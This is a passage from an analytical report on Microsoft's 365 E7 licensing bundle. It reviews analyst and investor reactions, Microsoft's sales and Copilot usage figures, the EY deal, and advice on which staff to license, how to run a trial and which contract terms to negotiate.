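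They also saw a risk that companies with software from many suppliers would avoid E7 for fear of becoming dependent on Microsoft. In another of their surveys, only about 9% of enterprises counted agentic AI among their top three criteria for choosing a supplier. That gives little support to the idea that buyers were looking for a product like E7, but the survey dates from the first half of 2025, and interest may have grown by the time E7 went on sale.

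### Whether E7 is more than a dearer tier

Some of the most favourable comments on E7 came from Directions on Microsoft, before the price was official. Directions on Microsoft (2026) wrote on 2 March that E7 might be worth more than E5 and Copilot combined if it gave customers a simple and affordable way to license agents. The next day, Shelton (2026), in *Why Microsoft 365 E7 Is More Than Just a New Licensing Tier*, argued that Microsoft's aim with E7 was less to charge E5 customers more money than to secure its own place at the centre of companies' AI operations.

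Shelton argues that agents will work alongside employees and need the same controls, which Microsoft already sells as Entra, Purview and Defender. If a company extends these products to its agents, replacing Microsoft becomes harder, even if another supplier has better AI models.

He also expected Microsoft to change how it charges. Companies had hesitated to give everyone Copilot because they could see the cost of each licence immediately. If Microsoft charged by use, it could switch on AI for a whole workforce and bill only for what people did with it, so customers would waste less money on unused licences. Shelton described two ways this could work: a fixed fee with extra charges for demanding tasks, or a mostly usage-based price.

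Microsoft chose the fixed fee with extra charges for metered services, so Shelton was right about the direction, but customers got fewer of the benefits he had hoped for. The licence costs $99 per user per month whether or not anyone uses it. A company that gives E7 to 1,000 people who hardly use the AI features still spends $39,000 a month more than it would on E5. By June, Shelton had become more critical and was calling the licence fee a down payment.

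### What stock market analysts hoped for

Investors considered E7 as part of a larger question about whether Microsoft's office business could keep growing. Karl Keirstead of the Swiss bank UBS wrote in March that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving into office work and competing directly with Microsoft's most important products. According to iTiger's *UBS*, Keirstead lowered the bank's price target, its estimate of what the shares would be worth, from $600 to $510. He kept his "buy" rating but said the outlook for Microsoft 365 and Copilot had to improve to justify a higher valuation.

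Keirstead took E7, along with changes in Microsoft's leadership, as evidence of "a sense of urgency". He was praising Microsoft's management more than the bundle, and his comments would apply whether or not E7 was good value for an employee.

TD Cowen, an American investment bank, expected Copilot adoption to increase Microsoft's revenue. AllMind AI's *TD Cowen raises Microsoft stock estimates on Copilot adoption* reports that the bank raised its forecast for annual growth in Office 365 commercial cloud revenue from 13.5% to about 15% between fiscal 2026 and 2030. By fiscal 2030, that revenue would be about 5% higher than in the earlier forecast. TD Cowen expected the share of users with Copilot to rise from roughly 4% to 17% over the same period, helped by E7 and Copilot Cowork.

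TD Cowen's forecast of 17% would put Copilot on about 76 million of 450 million seats by 2030, five times as many as in January. Five out of six users would still not have it. TD Cowen's optimism is compatible with Miller's view that E7 suits a minority, because Microsoft can earn a lot from a product that most of its customers' employees do not need.

Slowinski, an analyst at the French bank BNP Paribas, forecast more than 25 million paid Copilot seats by the end of June, PWS reports, and argued that Microsoft could sell Copilot to its huge base of existing customers as the product improved. Microsoft passed 30 million seats that summer.

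The American investment bank William Blair repeated its "outperform" rating on the day of the announcement, according to MarketBeat. It emphasised Copilot Cowork, which, in TMGM's summary of the bank's view, takes Microsoft from generating and summarising text to carrying out whole tasks. Since June, Cowork has brought Microsoft revenue beyond the licence fee. This is good for shareholders, but it is an extra cost for customers, which McKeon-White wanted the bundle's price to include.

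### The fear that agents will replace office software

Kirkpatrick and Montenegro called E7 a "protective moat" against newer AI companies. Those companies sell agents that work on top of a customer's existing software, and hope to eventually offer a lighter and cheaper alternative to agents from Microsoft and other established suppliers. E7 includes Microsoft's agents and controls in the main subscription, which gives customers less reason to consider other suppliers.

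Investors also worried that agents would reduce the number of seats. *Microsoft FY 3Q'26* by MBI Deep Dives quotes Microsoft's response from its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026. The company described seat prices as "entitlements to some consumption", a convenient way to buy a basic amount of AI use. Customers pay extra for any use beyond that amount. Microsoft added that agents as well as people could have these packages.

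On this view, Microsoft can lose seats without losing revenue, provided that usage grows enough. Suppose a company with 1,000 E7 licences cuts its staff by 100. Microsoft loses $9,900 a month in licence fees, but recovers it if each of the remaining 900 people uses another $11 of credits a month. That is not much, since one medium Cowork task can cost $7. This argument is weaker if the company runs its agents on another supplier's platform, because Microsoft would then lose the seats without gaining the usage.

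Spataro defended the per-user price by saying that customers wanted it, and told Kahn that he probably had "the most data points of anyone in the industry". In Futurum's survey from the first half of 2026, however, 34% of enterprise software buyers paid mainly by consumption and only 17% mainly per user. In companies with revenue above $10 billion, the per-user share was 11%.

The same survey also asked what buyers would prefer in future:

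| Preferred way of paying for enterprise software | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| By consumption | 30% |
| Fixed price | 22% |
| By results achieved | 22% |
| Per user | 20% |

Per-user pricing came last in Futurum's survey, but 42% of buyers chose either a fixed price or a price per user, and both make the bill easier to predict. Spataro may be right that customers want predictability but overstate how many want to pay per user. He was also speaking about Microsoft's customers, who have paid for office software per user for years, whereas Futurum asked about enterprise software in general.

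### Microsoft's evidence of demand

Microsoft said little in direct reply to the critics, and Althoff gave no figures to support his claim that customers had outgrown E5. In its announcement to resellers, Microsoft said that many customers were experimenting with agents and were "stuck between pilots and scale". It said they now asked how to deploy AI securely and get measurable results, rather than what AI could do.

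Futurum's research partly supports this account. Futurum estimates that 60% of AI projects never get past the pilot phase, but it says this is because companies cannot tell what return they are getting. Agent 365 can help a company that has held back because of security, but E7 does little to show a company whether Copilot saves its staff any time.

Microsoft also had an answer for companies that do not want to rely on one AI supplier. Spataro told Kahn that "there's a new king of the hill" at least every 60 days, and that customers wanted a platform that let them change models without changing vendors.

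That does not fully answer an objection from Kush Patel, chief technology officer of Tusker, a Microsoft partner in Chicago. In TechTarget's *Enterprises aren't rushing to Microsoft 365 E7's AI promise*, Patel says that many finance teams like Copilot in Excel, while developers use Claude Code and marketers use Google's Gemini. Claude Code and Gemini have their own subscriptions, and Claude in Copilot does not replace them. A company could easily buy E7 for all three departments and still pay for both.

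### Whether low Copilot sales count against the bundle

The most common objection to E7 was that few customers had wanted Copilot, its main component. Office 365 for IT Pros doubted that a company unwilling to pay $30 for Copilot would pay $39 for the bundle. Miller also thought Copilot's limited appeal could mean trouble for E7.

Others treated the low sales as the reason for the bundle. *What Microsoft 365 E7 Is and Why It Exists*, by the licensing consultancy Redress Compliance, notes that many companies had found Copilot's benefits hard to measure and had resisted renewing it at $30. If Copilot is part of the main subscription, Microsoft no longer has to convince customers separately that it is worth the money. The consultancy sees this as a natural route from E5 to E7.

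A company may buy a bundle even if it has turned down every part of it. Suppose a company on E5 thinks that, per user and month, Copilot is worth $22, Agent 365 $12 and the Entra Suite $7. It would buy none of them separately, because their list prices are $30, $15 and $12 (or $9 for the Entra Suite with the E5 discount). But E7 adds all three to E5 for $39, which is less than the $41 they are worth to the company, so it has a reason to upgrade. If it has no use for Agent 365 or the Entra Suite, however, it would be paying $39 for Copilot, which it had refused at $30.

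The objection from Office 365 for IT Pros therefore depends on Agent 365 and the Entra Suite as much as on Copilot. In March, those two products did little to answer it. Gartner thought Agent 365 was unfinished, and Directions on Microsoft had seen little interest in the Entra Suite. The objection was right for a company with no agents to govern and no VPN to replace.

The 3.3% share of seats with Copilot in January was also a poor guide to E7's prospects. It predated Wave 3 and counted frontline workers and small businesses, who are unlikely to buy Microsoft's most expensive plan for large organisations. Paid Copilot seats then doubled in about half a year, which further weakens the objection but does not show that people wanted the whole bundle.

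Gartner surveyed IT and AI leaders about E7 in May, the month the bundle went on sale. Only 4% said their organisation was "highly likely" to upgrade within a year, and another 16% said "somewhat likely". The share of employees with E7 could be far lower, because organisations may not act on these intentions, and those that upgrade may do so for only a few of their staff.

Max Goss, a Gartner analyst, compares this reluctance with E5's slow start. Microsoft had to persuade customers with large discounts and examples of companies that had found E5 worth the price. Seven years after its launch, E5 had reached 12% of the installed base, yet by January 2026 Microsoft named it as one of the main reasons for its rising revenue per user. If E7 follows the same course, weak demand in the first year would not mean it had failed.

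E5 is a less encouraging precedent for buyers. Goss says that some customers reached the end of a discounted contract and found that E5 had not changed their business as they had hoped, probably because they had not had time to learn the features. Microsoft then wanted more money because the discounts had ended. The same could happen with E7, because a bundle can put Copilot on more computers without getting employees to use it.

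### Which verdicts have changed

Gartner's later comments are more favorable than its comments in March. Goss now calls E7 "a good deal" for a company that relies on Microsoft throughout, has deployed Copilot widely and uses mostly Microsoft agents. But he still thinks E7 is probably the wrong investment for companies that plan to use several AI suppliers or have not decided which tools to adopt widely. Gartner's doubts in March were about most office workers, and it has not withdrawn them for other customers.

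In his report, updated on 21 September, Miller advises most organisations to wait before licensing E7 broadly and to begin with a small group of heavy AI users. He was still this cautious after the July price rise and almost five months of sales.

Stock market analysts changed their views much more. UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers* lists every change in the bank's price target, with the share price on the day.

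| Date in 2026 | Microsoft share price | UBS price target |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | $451.14 | $600 |
| 24 March | $372.74 | $510 |
| 26 July | $381.70 | $480 |
| 30 July | $451.10 | $525 |
| 14 October | $533.69 | $675 |
| 29 October | $530.14 | $700 |

UBS lowered its price target again in late July, almost three months after E7 went on sale, and raised it four days later, after Microsoft reported quarterly results. By the end of October, Microsoft's shares had gained 42% since March. UBS kept its "buy" rating throughout. It does investment banking work for Microsoft and owns Microsoft shares, which is a reason to give more weight to the changes in its target than to its rating.

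Other banks also became more positive. Stifel upgraded Microsoft from "hold" to "buy" on 22 September and raised its price target from $530 to $575, citing the company's AI business, growth in Azure and the spread of Copilot, according to Eastmoney's *微软获多家投行看好 分析师称Azure与Copilot有望加速增长* (2026). Wells Fargo was similarly optimistic about Azure and Copilot, according to Jadeja's *Wall Street Sees 40% Upside For Microsoft* (2026).

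In October, IT-Times' *Microsoft im Fokus* (2026) linked UBS's higher price target to the strength of Azure and Microsoft 365, and IT-Times' *Microsoft* (2026) gave the same two reasons for an increase by Jefferies. Azure appears in all four explanations, so the recovery in Microsoft's shares does not show how investors judged E7. TD Cowen did name the bundle when it raised its revenue forecast in the spring, but left its price target at $540.

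## What sales and usage figures show since the launch

Microsoft has reported E7 sales on two earnings calls, on 29 July and 28 October 2026, but gave no exact number of seats on either. In July, it said that hundreds of enterprise customers had bought "millions of seats" within two months of the launch. By October, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the suite had thousands of customers. They included the asset manager BlackRock, the travel technology company Amadeus, the payments company Fiserv, the optics manufacturer Zeiss and the health department of New South Wales. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, again spoke of "millions of paid seats".

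The number of customers at least doubled between the two calls, from under 1,000 to 2,000 or more. Part of the increase may come from a wider definition, because Microsoft counted "enterprise customers" in July and "customers" in October. The number of seats may have grown much less. "Millions" could mean two million or nine million, so the total may have quadrupled or barely changed.

These figures are imprecise, but they show that the average buyer in July had at least 2,000 seats, so large organisations dominated the early sales. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats. Two million E7 seats would be 0.4% of that total, and nine million would be about 2%.

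### Copilot seats and Microsoft 365 revenue

Microsoft gives more detail about Copilot and about Microsoft 365 as a whole. The table shows its quarterly results. The April figure for Copilot seats comes from *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results*, by Microsoft 365 for IT Pros. Growth rates are year over year.

| Results published in 2026 | Paid Copilot seats | Growth in Microsoft 365 commercial cloud revenue | Growth in commercial seats |
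|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15 million | 17% | 6% |
| April | 20 million | 19% | 6% |
| July | Over 30 million | 14% (16% adjusted) | 6% |
| October | Not disclosed | 17% (18% adjusted) | 5% |

Copilot seats doubled in six months, and large customers contributed a lot to the increase. In July Microsoft named NHS England, which was rolling Copilot out to 505,000 staff; KPMG, with 276,000; HSBC, with 200,000; and ten organisations that had each bought at least 60,000 seats. Together with EY, these customers would make up about 2 million of the 30 million seats. Microsoft presented all of them except EY as Copilot customers and did not say whether any of those had bought E7.

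Microsoft 365 for IT Pros is less positive, calculating that 30 million seats are still only about 6.5% of the total after three years of heavy promotion. It also notes that large deals tend to close in the last quarter of Microsoft's fiscal year, April to June, when customers can get discounts on the products Microsoft most wants to sell. Customers may therefore have bought some of the 10 million seats added in that quarter earlier than they otherwise would have.

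A new total in the October results could have helped test this explanation, but Microsoft didn't give one. When Tal Liani of Bank of America asked about the total, Hood confirmed that Microsoft had left it out and said the company had talked about "momentum in revenue and usage" instead. Growth may have slowed after the year-end deals, but Microsoft gave no reason for the omission.

Microsoft has not disclosed how many Copilot seats come from E7. Every E7 licence includes Copilot. If Microsoft counts E7 seats in its Copilot total and the users did not have Copilot before, E7 could account for between a fifth and nearly all of the 10 million new seats. But many E7 users probably had Copilot already. EY, for example, had 150,000 Copilot users before it adopted E7, so its 400,000 E7 licences would add only about 250,000 Copilot seats.

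E7's effect on revenue is even harder to find. Revenue grew fastest in the quarter before E7 went on sale, for which Microsoft's *Productivity and Business Processes* gives a rate of 19%. Exchange rates probably helped. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows that its entire cloud business grew by 29% in dollars in the same quarter, but by 25% without currency effects. The adjusted rates for July and October account for unusually high revenue in the same quarters of the previous year.

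The October rate is not fully comparable with the earlier ones either. eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* reports that Microsoft now counts GitHub's cloud services and Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security teams, as part of Microsoft 365 commercial. Hood attributed October's better-than-expected revenue to GitHub Copilot, which is not part of E7.

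In both July and October, Hood named E7 among the products that raised revenue per user, but always together with Copilot and E5. The overall growth rate cannot be used to separate their effects, as a rough calculation shows. Judging by Microsoft's published growth figures, Microsoft 365 brought in about $25 billion from businesses in the quarter before the launch. If two million users moved from E5 to E7 at list price, Microsoft would gain $234 million a quarter, or just under 1% of that revenue. If they already had Copilot, the gain would be $54 million, or about 0.2%. Changes in exchange rates and accounting can easily hide amounts of this size.

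### Weaker sales of the cheaper products

In October Hood admitted "weaker sales execution" in E3 and in products Microsoft sells separately, and said this had affected seat growth, which slowed from 6% to 5%. One percentage point is about 4.5 million seats, although rounding could make the real slowdown larger or smaller.

Hood said Microsoft was still working out how to balance its traditional per-user sales with its newer business in E7, Copilot and usage-based products. The sales quotas that Kelley described may be part of the reason, since salespeople who earn more from E7 upgrades have less reason to pursue new E3 customers. Hood did not make that connection, and weaker demand for E3 could also have contributed. Microsoft expected some improvement in the following quarter.

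Slower seat growth is not evidence that E7 is selling poorly, because a customer that upgrades 5,000 people from E5 to E7 pays Microsoft more but adds no seats. Most new seats come from small businesses and frontline workers, who are not E7's market.

### EY's 400,000 seats

EY, the accounting and consulting firm, is the only E7 customer whose number of seats Microsoft has announced. Satya Nadella called the deal "our largest win to date" in July. At list price, EY's 400,000 seats would cost $39.6 million a month, or about $475 million a year, which is $187 million a year more than E5. Neither company has published what EY pays. A customer of this size negotiates its own terms, and a supplier that wants a well-known first customer has good reason to offer a large discount.

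EY also has commercial reasons to use E7 that most companies lack. In a press release of 21 May, EY (2026) announced that the two companies would jointly invest more than $1 billion over five years to help clients adopt AI. Teams from EY and Microsoft will build and deploy AI systems for those clients. EY calls itself "Client Zero" because it tries out Microsoft's technology on its own staff first. Before E7 launched, EY (2024) already described itself as one of Microsoft's top global systems integrator partners, which are firms that install software for clients and connect it to their other systems.

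EY's purchase is weak evidence of what a manufacturer or a hospital would gain from E7, because EY can use its experience with the product to win consulting work. The licences may therefore be worth buying for EY even if they save its own staff little time. Purchases by BlackRock or Zeiss would be better evidence, but Microsoft has not revealed how many seats they bought or for which employees.

EY also reports that its first 150,000 Copilot users became 15% more productive. For someone who works 160 hours a month, that would equal 24 extra hours of work. At $50 an hour, 47 minutes would be enough to cover the extra monthly cost of E7 over E5. But EY does not explain how it measured productivity, and the result is for Copilot alone, before the firm had Agent 365 or the rest of the bundle.

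### Whether employees use what their employers bought

Microsoft publishes many growth rates for Copilot use but few absolute numbers. In July it reported that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year and that average weekly engagement was level with Outlook and Teams. It also said that new customers now reach "high usage" within days instead of months. Microsoft defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active each month, which is a lenient threshold if opening Copilot once a month counts as active.

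In October's figures, the number of daily Copilot users was up nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year. Microsoft did not give the number itself or make clear whether it includes people without a paid licence. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in January that, by Microsoft's account, "multiples more" employees used the basic Copilot Chat than had a paid Copilot licence. Without the number of daily users or an up-to-date seat total, outsiders cannot calculate what share of licence holders use Copilot on a normal working day.

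The figures for time saved have a similar weakness. Nadella said that a trial at NHS England had saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day. An employee would need to save slightly more than that in a month to cover E7's extra cost over E5. He did not say how the trial had measured the savings. A company could check this itself by timing a few routine tasks with and without Copilot.

There is even less evidence about the other parts of E7. Microsoft regularly reports how many agents are in the free Agent 365 registry, but these totals do not show whether anyone uses the paid functions. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros also asks how many of the agents do useful work and how many are experiments. On the July call, Hood praised Agent 365 for letting companies see and manage what their AI use costs, but did not say how many paying users it has. Neither call included figures on Entra Suite use.

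Microsoft has disclosed a little more about Cowork. In July, the first month in which all customers had to pay to use it, thousands were "already paying for and actively using it". In October, Microsoft reported that the number of Copilot customers using credits had grown by more than 75% in a quarter. The second figure also covers other services that use credits, so it cannot be added to the first. Both figures count customers rather than revenue, so a bank with 10,000 frequent users counts the same as a small firm that tried a few tasks.

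Microsoft expects usage-based revenue to take time. Brad Reback, an analyst at Stifel, asked whether it would grow as fast in Microsoft 365 as it had for GitHub Copilot. Nadella replied that programmers were already used to paying this way, and Hood expected "a slower move outside of coding". Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that Microsoft's resellers are helping customers work out when the licence is enough and when to pay for credits. None of these results gives E7 customers an average for what similar companies spend on Cowork.

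### Why many companies are holding back

In August, TechTarget reported that companies were in no hurry to buy E7. It interviewed three people who work with customers: Max Goss of Gartner, Kush Patel of the Microsoft partner Tusker, and Adam Mansfield of UpperEdge, which advises companies on IT purchases. Goss had seen "a few customers that are interested in going to E7, but not many". The article does not quote any company that had bought E7 or turned it down.

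Patel's clients do not know how many of the products they would use and fear paying for the rest. A company that already has other suppliers' software for the same jobs would also have to pay to replace it. Patel suggests adding Copilot or Agent 365 to an existing plan first and moving to E7 if the trial works, because "once you go to E7, you can't downgrade". His caution deserves some weight, since a Microsoft partner would normally benefit from selling the larger bundle.

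Goss pointed to the length of Microsoft's contracts, which tend to last three or five years. OpenAI and Anthropic generally offer one-year contracts. Customers are reluctant to commit for so long when AI changes so quickly, even if they think E7 is a reasonable purchase today.

Mansfield was more concerned about charges beyond the licence. Besides Cowork and the Work IQ APIs, he mentioned Security Copilot, which includes a limited amount of computing capacity and costs extra above that. He was right that such charges make bills unpredictable, but he overstated the cost of Copilot Studio for E7 customers by describing it as entirely usage-based. Employees with a Copilot licence can run some of its agents at no extra charge.

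In Gartner's May survey, only 4% of respondents thought their organisation "highly likely" to upgrade within a year, which points to the same reluctance. TechTarget does not give the number of people surveyed, so the margin of error is unknown. The survey also came before the charges for Cowork and Microsoft's first sales figures for E7.

These results are compatible with sales of millions of seats, because Gartner counted organisations and Microsoft counted licences. Suppose 10,000 large organisations could buy E7. If 4% of them bought it for an average of 5,000 employees each, Microsoft would have 400 customers and two million seats, which matches its description in July. The other 9,600 organisations would not yet have bought it.

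By October, Microsoft had thousands of E7 customers, up from the first few hundred. But a company counts as a customer whether it buys E7 for all its staff or for a small group, and Microsoft has not said how many have done either. Many may therefore be following Patel's recommendation on a smaller scale, by trying E7 with a few employees before deciding about the rest.

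## Deciding who gets a licence and on what contract terms

An organisation can usually add E7 seats at any time, but it may not be able to remove them before the contract ends. Before signing, it should therefore check which version it can buy, which parts of the suite it already has and which employees would use the rest.

### Who can buy it

| Customer | Version | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | E7 | On sale since 1 May 2026 |
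| US government bodies in the standard government cloud (GCC) | G7 | On sale since 1 October 2026, with features still to come |
| US government customers in GCC High or the Department of Defense cloud | G7 | Not on sale in mid-October; Microsoft was aiming for the end of the year |
| Schools and universities | A7 | On sale since 1 October 2026 |
| Frontline workers | None | Employers have to combine separate products |

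Microsoft offers GCC to federal, state, local and tribal bodies and reserves GCC High for regulated agencies and their contractors. *Microsoft 365 G7 Is Here. Mostly. Sort Of* (Miller, 2026) reported on 14 October that GCC High and Defense customers still had a while to wait for G7. Microsoft does not offer Copilot in other countries' government clouds, but public bodies that use its ordinary commercial cloud can buy E7, as the health department of New South Wales has done.

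G7 still lacks some of E7's features. According to *Microsoft 365 G7 Launches for Government Community Cloud* (Jamison, 2026), Microsoft planned to add Copilot Cowork and new editing tools for Word, Excel and PowerPoint later. Agent 365 had its core management functions at launch, but its security and risk functions still needed government authorisation. An agency that wants G7 for any of these missing features should wait until they are available. Federal agencies in GCC High may have a cheaper way to start using Copilot. Licensing School's *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High* describes a federal purchasing agreement that gives users of G5, the government version of E5, free access to Copilot for up to 12 months.

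Licensing School's *Entra Tenant Governance* reports that A7 comes in versions for staff and students. Schools can also get it through the Student Use Benefit, which provides pupil licences to schools that pay for staff licences. But Microsoft plans to retire that benefit from 1 January 2028 and to change academic prices from 1 May 2027, according to Everything ICT's *Microsoft education licensing changes* (2026). Both changes apply only when a school renews or extends its agreement, so renewing shortly before either date would postpone them. This makes the renewal date worth checking, but it isn't a reason to choose A7. A school that mainly wants Copilot can buy the academic version, which cost $18 per user per month at launch, according to Neowin's *Microsoft brings 365 Copilot to schools for $18/month*.

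There is no F7 for frontline staff, whom Shelton divides into two groups. The first group never opens Copilot but deals with agents, such as an HR agent that answers questions about benefits. Shelton thinks these workers need security, compliance and agent governance licences, though under the narrower reading of Microsoft's rules only the agent's owner needs Agent 365. The second group, which includes technicians who diagnose machines with an AI assistant, also needs Copilot.

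Topedia Blog reports that since December, Microsoft has sold F3, a frontline plan, bundled with the Defender and Purview suites at the same price as buying them separately. *Microsoft’s Multiple Equivalent Offer (MEO)* (Kelley, 2026) puts F3 with security and compliance add-ons at around $22 a month. Adding Agent 365 brings that to $37, and adding Copilot brings it to $67. Even with the Entra Suite at its full price of $12, the total is $79, which is $20 less than E7.

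### What the organisation already has

A buyer can compare its own invoices with Microsoft's product terms, which list the components of each tier. Kelley gives examples of the replacements Microsoft offers: Defender for CrowdStrike, Entra ID P2 for Okta, and Purview and Intune for separate data protection and device management tools. An E5 customer already has all these Microsoft products, so replacing their competitors is no reason to buy E7. The relevant addition in E7 is the Entra Suite, which could replace a VPN or a web filter such as Zscaler's.

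Switching products also costs money. A security team has to rewrite its detection rules and response procedures, and a company that leaves Okta has to reconnect its cloud applications. The old contract may still have months left.

A company with 1,000 employees on E5 might pay $8 per user per month for its VPN and web filter, under a contract with nine months left. If moving to the Entra Suite costs $60,000, the company loses $36,000 in the first year, because it saves only three months' fees. After that it saves $96,000 a year. E7 for everyone costs $468,000 a year more than E5, so that saving covers about a fifth of the difference, and the company has to justify the rest by what it gains from Copilot and Agent 365.

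A larger licence bill may also make the support contract more expensive. According to Kelley, Microsoft charges large customers for its Unified Support service as a percentage of what they spent over the previous 12 months.

### Sorting staff by need

Kelley advises dividing employees into types about a year before renewal, because a company that hasn't done so finds it hard to explain why it shouldn't buy the same bundle for everyone. These are reasonable starting points at list price:

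| Employees | Licence to start with | Monthly price | When to choose E7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Copilot users who also run agents | E7 | $99 | Now |
| Administrators and agent owners who rarely use Copilot | E5 and Agent 365 | $75 | When they use Copilot regularly |
| Regular Copilot users without agents | E5 and Copilot | $90 | When they also need Agent 365 or the Entra Suite |
| Occasional users | Existing E3 or E5, with the basic Copilot Chat | $39 or $60 | When a trial shows that people in similar jobs benefit |
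| Frontline workers | F3, with add-ons where needed | From about $22 with security and compliance | Rarely |

According to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs 13 August 2026* (2026), Microsoft's August guidance required a paid Agent 365 licence only for users who need premium functions. Many agent owners can therefore start with the free registry.

The standalone Copilot licences that Microsoft introduced in December suit people who have no Microsoft 365 plan, such as contractors or staff at a subsidiary that uses Google's office software. Copilot would probably be less useful to them, since much of its context comes from emails and files in Microsoft 365. The standalone licence also lets a company keep Copilot for these users if it later moves them to a different office suite. The licence does not qualify them for Agent 365.

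In most large companies, this sorting gives some employees E7 and the rest E5, with or without add-ons. A mixture costs less than E7 for everyone but takes more work, because somebody has to move licences when people change jobs and check that agent users have the right ones. E5 with add-ons is the most flexible choice, since the company can drop a single product at renewal.

### A trial that could settle the question

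Patel told TechTarget that customers should check permissions before they turn Copilot on, so that it does not expose files shared by mistake. He also recommended having a policy on AI use and finding out which AI tools staff already use without approval.

A company on E5 could then ask for 120 volunteers from the jobs it is considering for E7 and give E7 to 60 of them, chosen at random, while the other 60 keep E5. Both groups are volunteers because people who ask for Copilot are likely to be keener on it than their colleagues. Upgrading 60 people for three months would add about $7,000 in licence costs at list price. Bechtle's *Microsoft 365 E7 is Here* lists a monthly term, but the $99 price is for an annual term, so a company should ask for the monthly price.

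The first month should be for training, which some disappointed E5 customers never had time for. In the second and third months, both groups record how long five or six routine tasks take them, including corrections. The company also measures errors, Cowork charges and weekly use of Copilot. Meanwhile, administrators try the paid functions of Agent 365 on real agents and move the trial group from the VPN to the Entra Suite.

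The value of the time saved has to cover usage as well as the licence. If the E7 group averages $25 of credits a month, the extra cost over E5 is $64 per person, or about 77 minutes of work at $50 an hour. With only 60 people per group, if monthly working time on these tasks has a standard deviation of three hours between people, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 65 minutes. The E7 group would therefore have to average about 2 hours and 20 minutes less per person each month before the company could be reasonably sure that the true saving covers the cost.

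Time savings can justify Copilot, but Agent 365 and the Entra Suite mainly benefit the IT department, so the company should judge them separately.

| Copilot saves enough time | IT uses Agent 365 or the Entra Suite | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Extend E7 to people in the same jobs |
| Yes | No | Buy Copilot on top of E5 |
| No | Yes | Buy the useful add-on for those who need it |
| No | No | Stay on E5 and test again before the next renewal |

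A good result for financial analysts is weak evidence that the product will help warehouse managers, so each new type of job needs its own smaller test. The company should write down the required saving before the trial starts, because enthusiasm for the product may otherwise influence how the company interprets the results.

### Why renewals produce E7 offers

Microsoft's sales quotas and reseller incentives both favour E7. Zuman and Meekel, in *Microsoft FY27 incentives*, expect account teams and suppliers to focus on growth, AI adoption and cloud use. A buyer will probably hear about E7 even if it asks only to renew E3.

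Kelley says a customer on E3 may be offered E3 with no discount, E5 at 40% off or E7 at 65% off. The discounts would shrink to nothing over five years. The next table shows the resulting monthly price per user, based on current list prices. Kelley gives year-by-year discounts only for E5, so the E7 column assumes that the discount shrinks in equal annual steps.

| Year | E3 | E5 | E7 |
|---|---|---|---|
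| 1 | $39.00 | $36.00 | $34.65 |
| 2 | $39.00 | $42.00 | $50.74 |
| 3 | $39.00 | $48.00 | $66.83 |
| 4 | $39.00 | $54.00 | $82.91 |
| 5 | $39.00 | $60.00 | $99.00 |

E7 is the cheapest of the three in the first year, but by the fifth it costs about two and a half times as much as E3. (Kelley puts the increase over E3 at 175%, which matches prices before July; at current prices it is 154%.) By then the customer may also have given up the other suppliers it could have used to bargain with Microsoft.

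The offer can still save money for a company that would have bought E5 and Copilot anyway, because the E7 price averages $66.83 over five years, far below their combined list price of $90. A company that needed only E3 pays an average of $27.83 more per user for things it had not asked for. Kelley says, without giving supporting figures, that Microsoft makes this kind of offer at every enterprise renewal.

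Microsoft may also propose E7 mid-contract, as a "step-up" from E5. Shelton warns that the company's sales teams take this offer directly to senior executives, often with a deadline tied to the end of Microsoft's fiscal year on 30 June. The amendment requires little paperwork, but its price can become the starting point for the next renewal. An IT department should brief its executives before Microsoft approaches them.

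### Clauses worth negotiating

The right to reduce seats is valuable to a company that is unsure how many people will use E7, but the company has to negotiate for it unless it buys through the subscription form of the Enterprise Agreement. If a company buys 1,000 seats for three years and finds after one year that 600 people don't need them, it wastes $561,600 over the remaining two years compared with giving those people E5. It could ask for the right to cut seats each year, or at least to switch some from E7 to E5.

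Kelley recommends two protections against a higher price at renewal. One is a discount that stays the same for the whole term or shrinks more slowly. The other is a "not-to-exceed" clause, which caps the next contract's price slightly above this contract's final-year price. A company needs both, because if the discount has disappeared by the final year, the cap is based on the full list price.

For usage charges, Mansfield advises customers to negotiate volume discounts on credits, the price above any threshold, and price protection for credits at renewal. A fixed price per credit does not fix the cost of a task, because Microsoft can change how many credits the task uses. The contract should also state which features the licence covers and that they remain included until the term ends. Spending limits in the admin center can cap total usage charges.

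Mansfield suggests asking for money from Microsoft's End Customer Investment Funds, which pay for outside experts to help with the rollout, and refusing to sign unless Microsoft commits to providing it. Shelton's main condition for a step-up is that the customer keeps the right to renegotiate everything at the next full renewal.

Mansfield and Shelton want customers to bring Azure and support contracts into the E7 negotiation, while Kelley wants a separate decision on every outside product that Microsoft offers to replace. A company can do both by deciding on each product separately, then holding one negotiation over everything it has chosen to buy. Kelley also suggests staggering outside suppliers' contracts so that some are still running when the Microsoft agreement comes up for renewal.

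### Starting small or licensing everyone

Miller of Directions on Microsoft recommends starting with a small group of IT staff and heavy AI users, and only once the company has a plan for getting value from E7. He expects later pressure to license everyone, as with E5.

Shelton expects coverage to grow even without that pressure. He argues that once one member of a team has an AI agent, the others will want one, so a company should plan for all its office workers to have E7 within the contract term. His examples, such as a lawyer who drafts research workflows, are believable but do not show how fast adoption will spread. Most of Microsoft's commercial seats still lack Copilot, so many companies could be a long way from giving all their office workers E7.

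If either prediction is right, a company that starts small will buy more seats later, possibly at a higher price. It can protect itself by fixing the price of additional seats in the first contract. It then gets most of the benefit of an early commitment without paying for seats nobody uses.

Licensing everyone at once makes sense for a company where most departments use Copilot daily and nearly all staff rely on agents. If those agents use Agent 365's premium functions, the broader reading of Microsoft's rules would require a licence for each employee who relies on them. Licensing everyone removes the work of tracking those employees and the risk of getting it wrong. It also suits a company that has already decided to replace its VPN and wants one supplier to be responsible for identity, security and AI.

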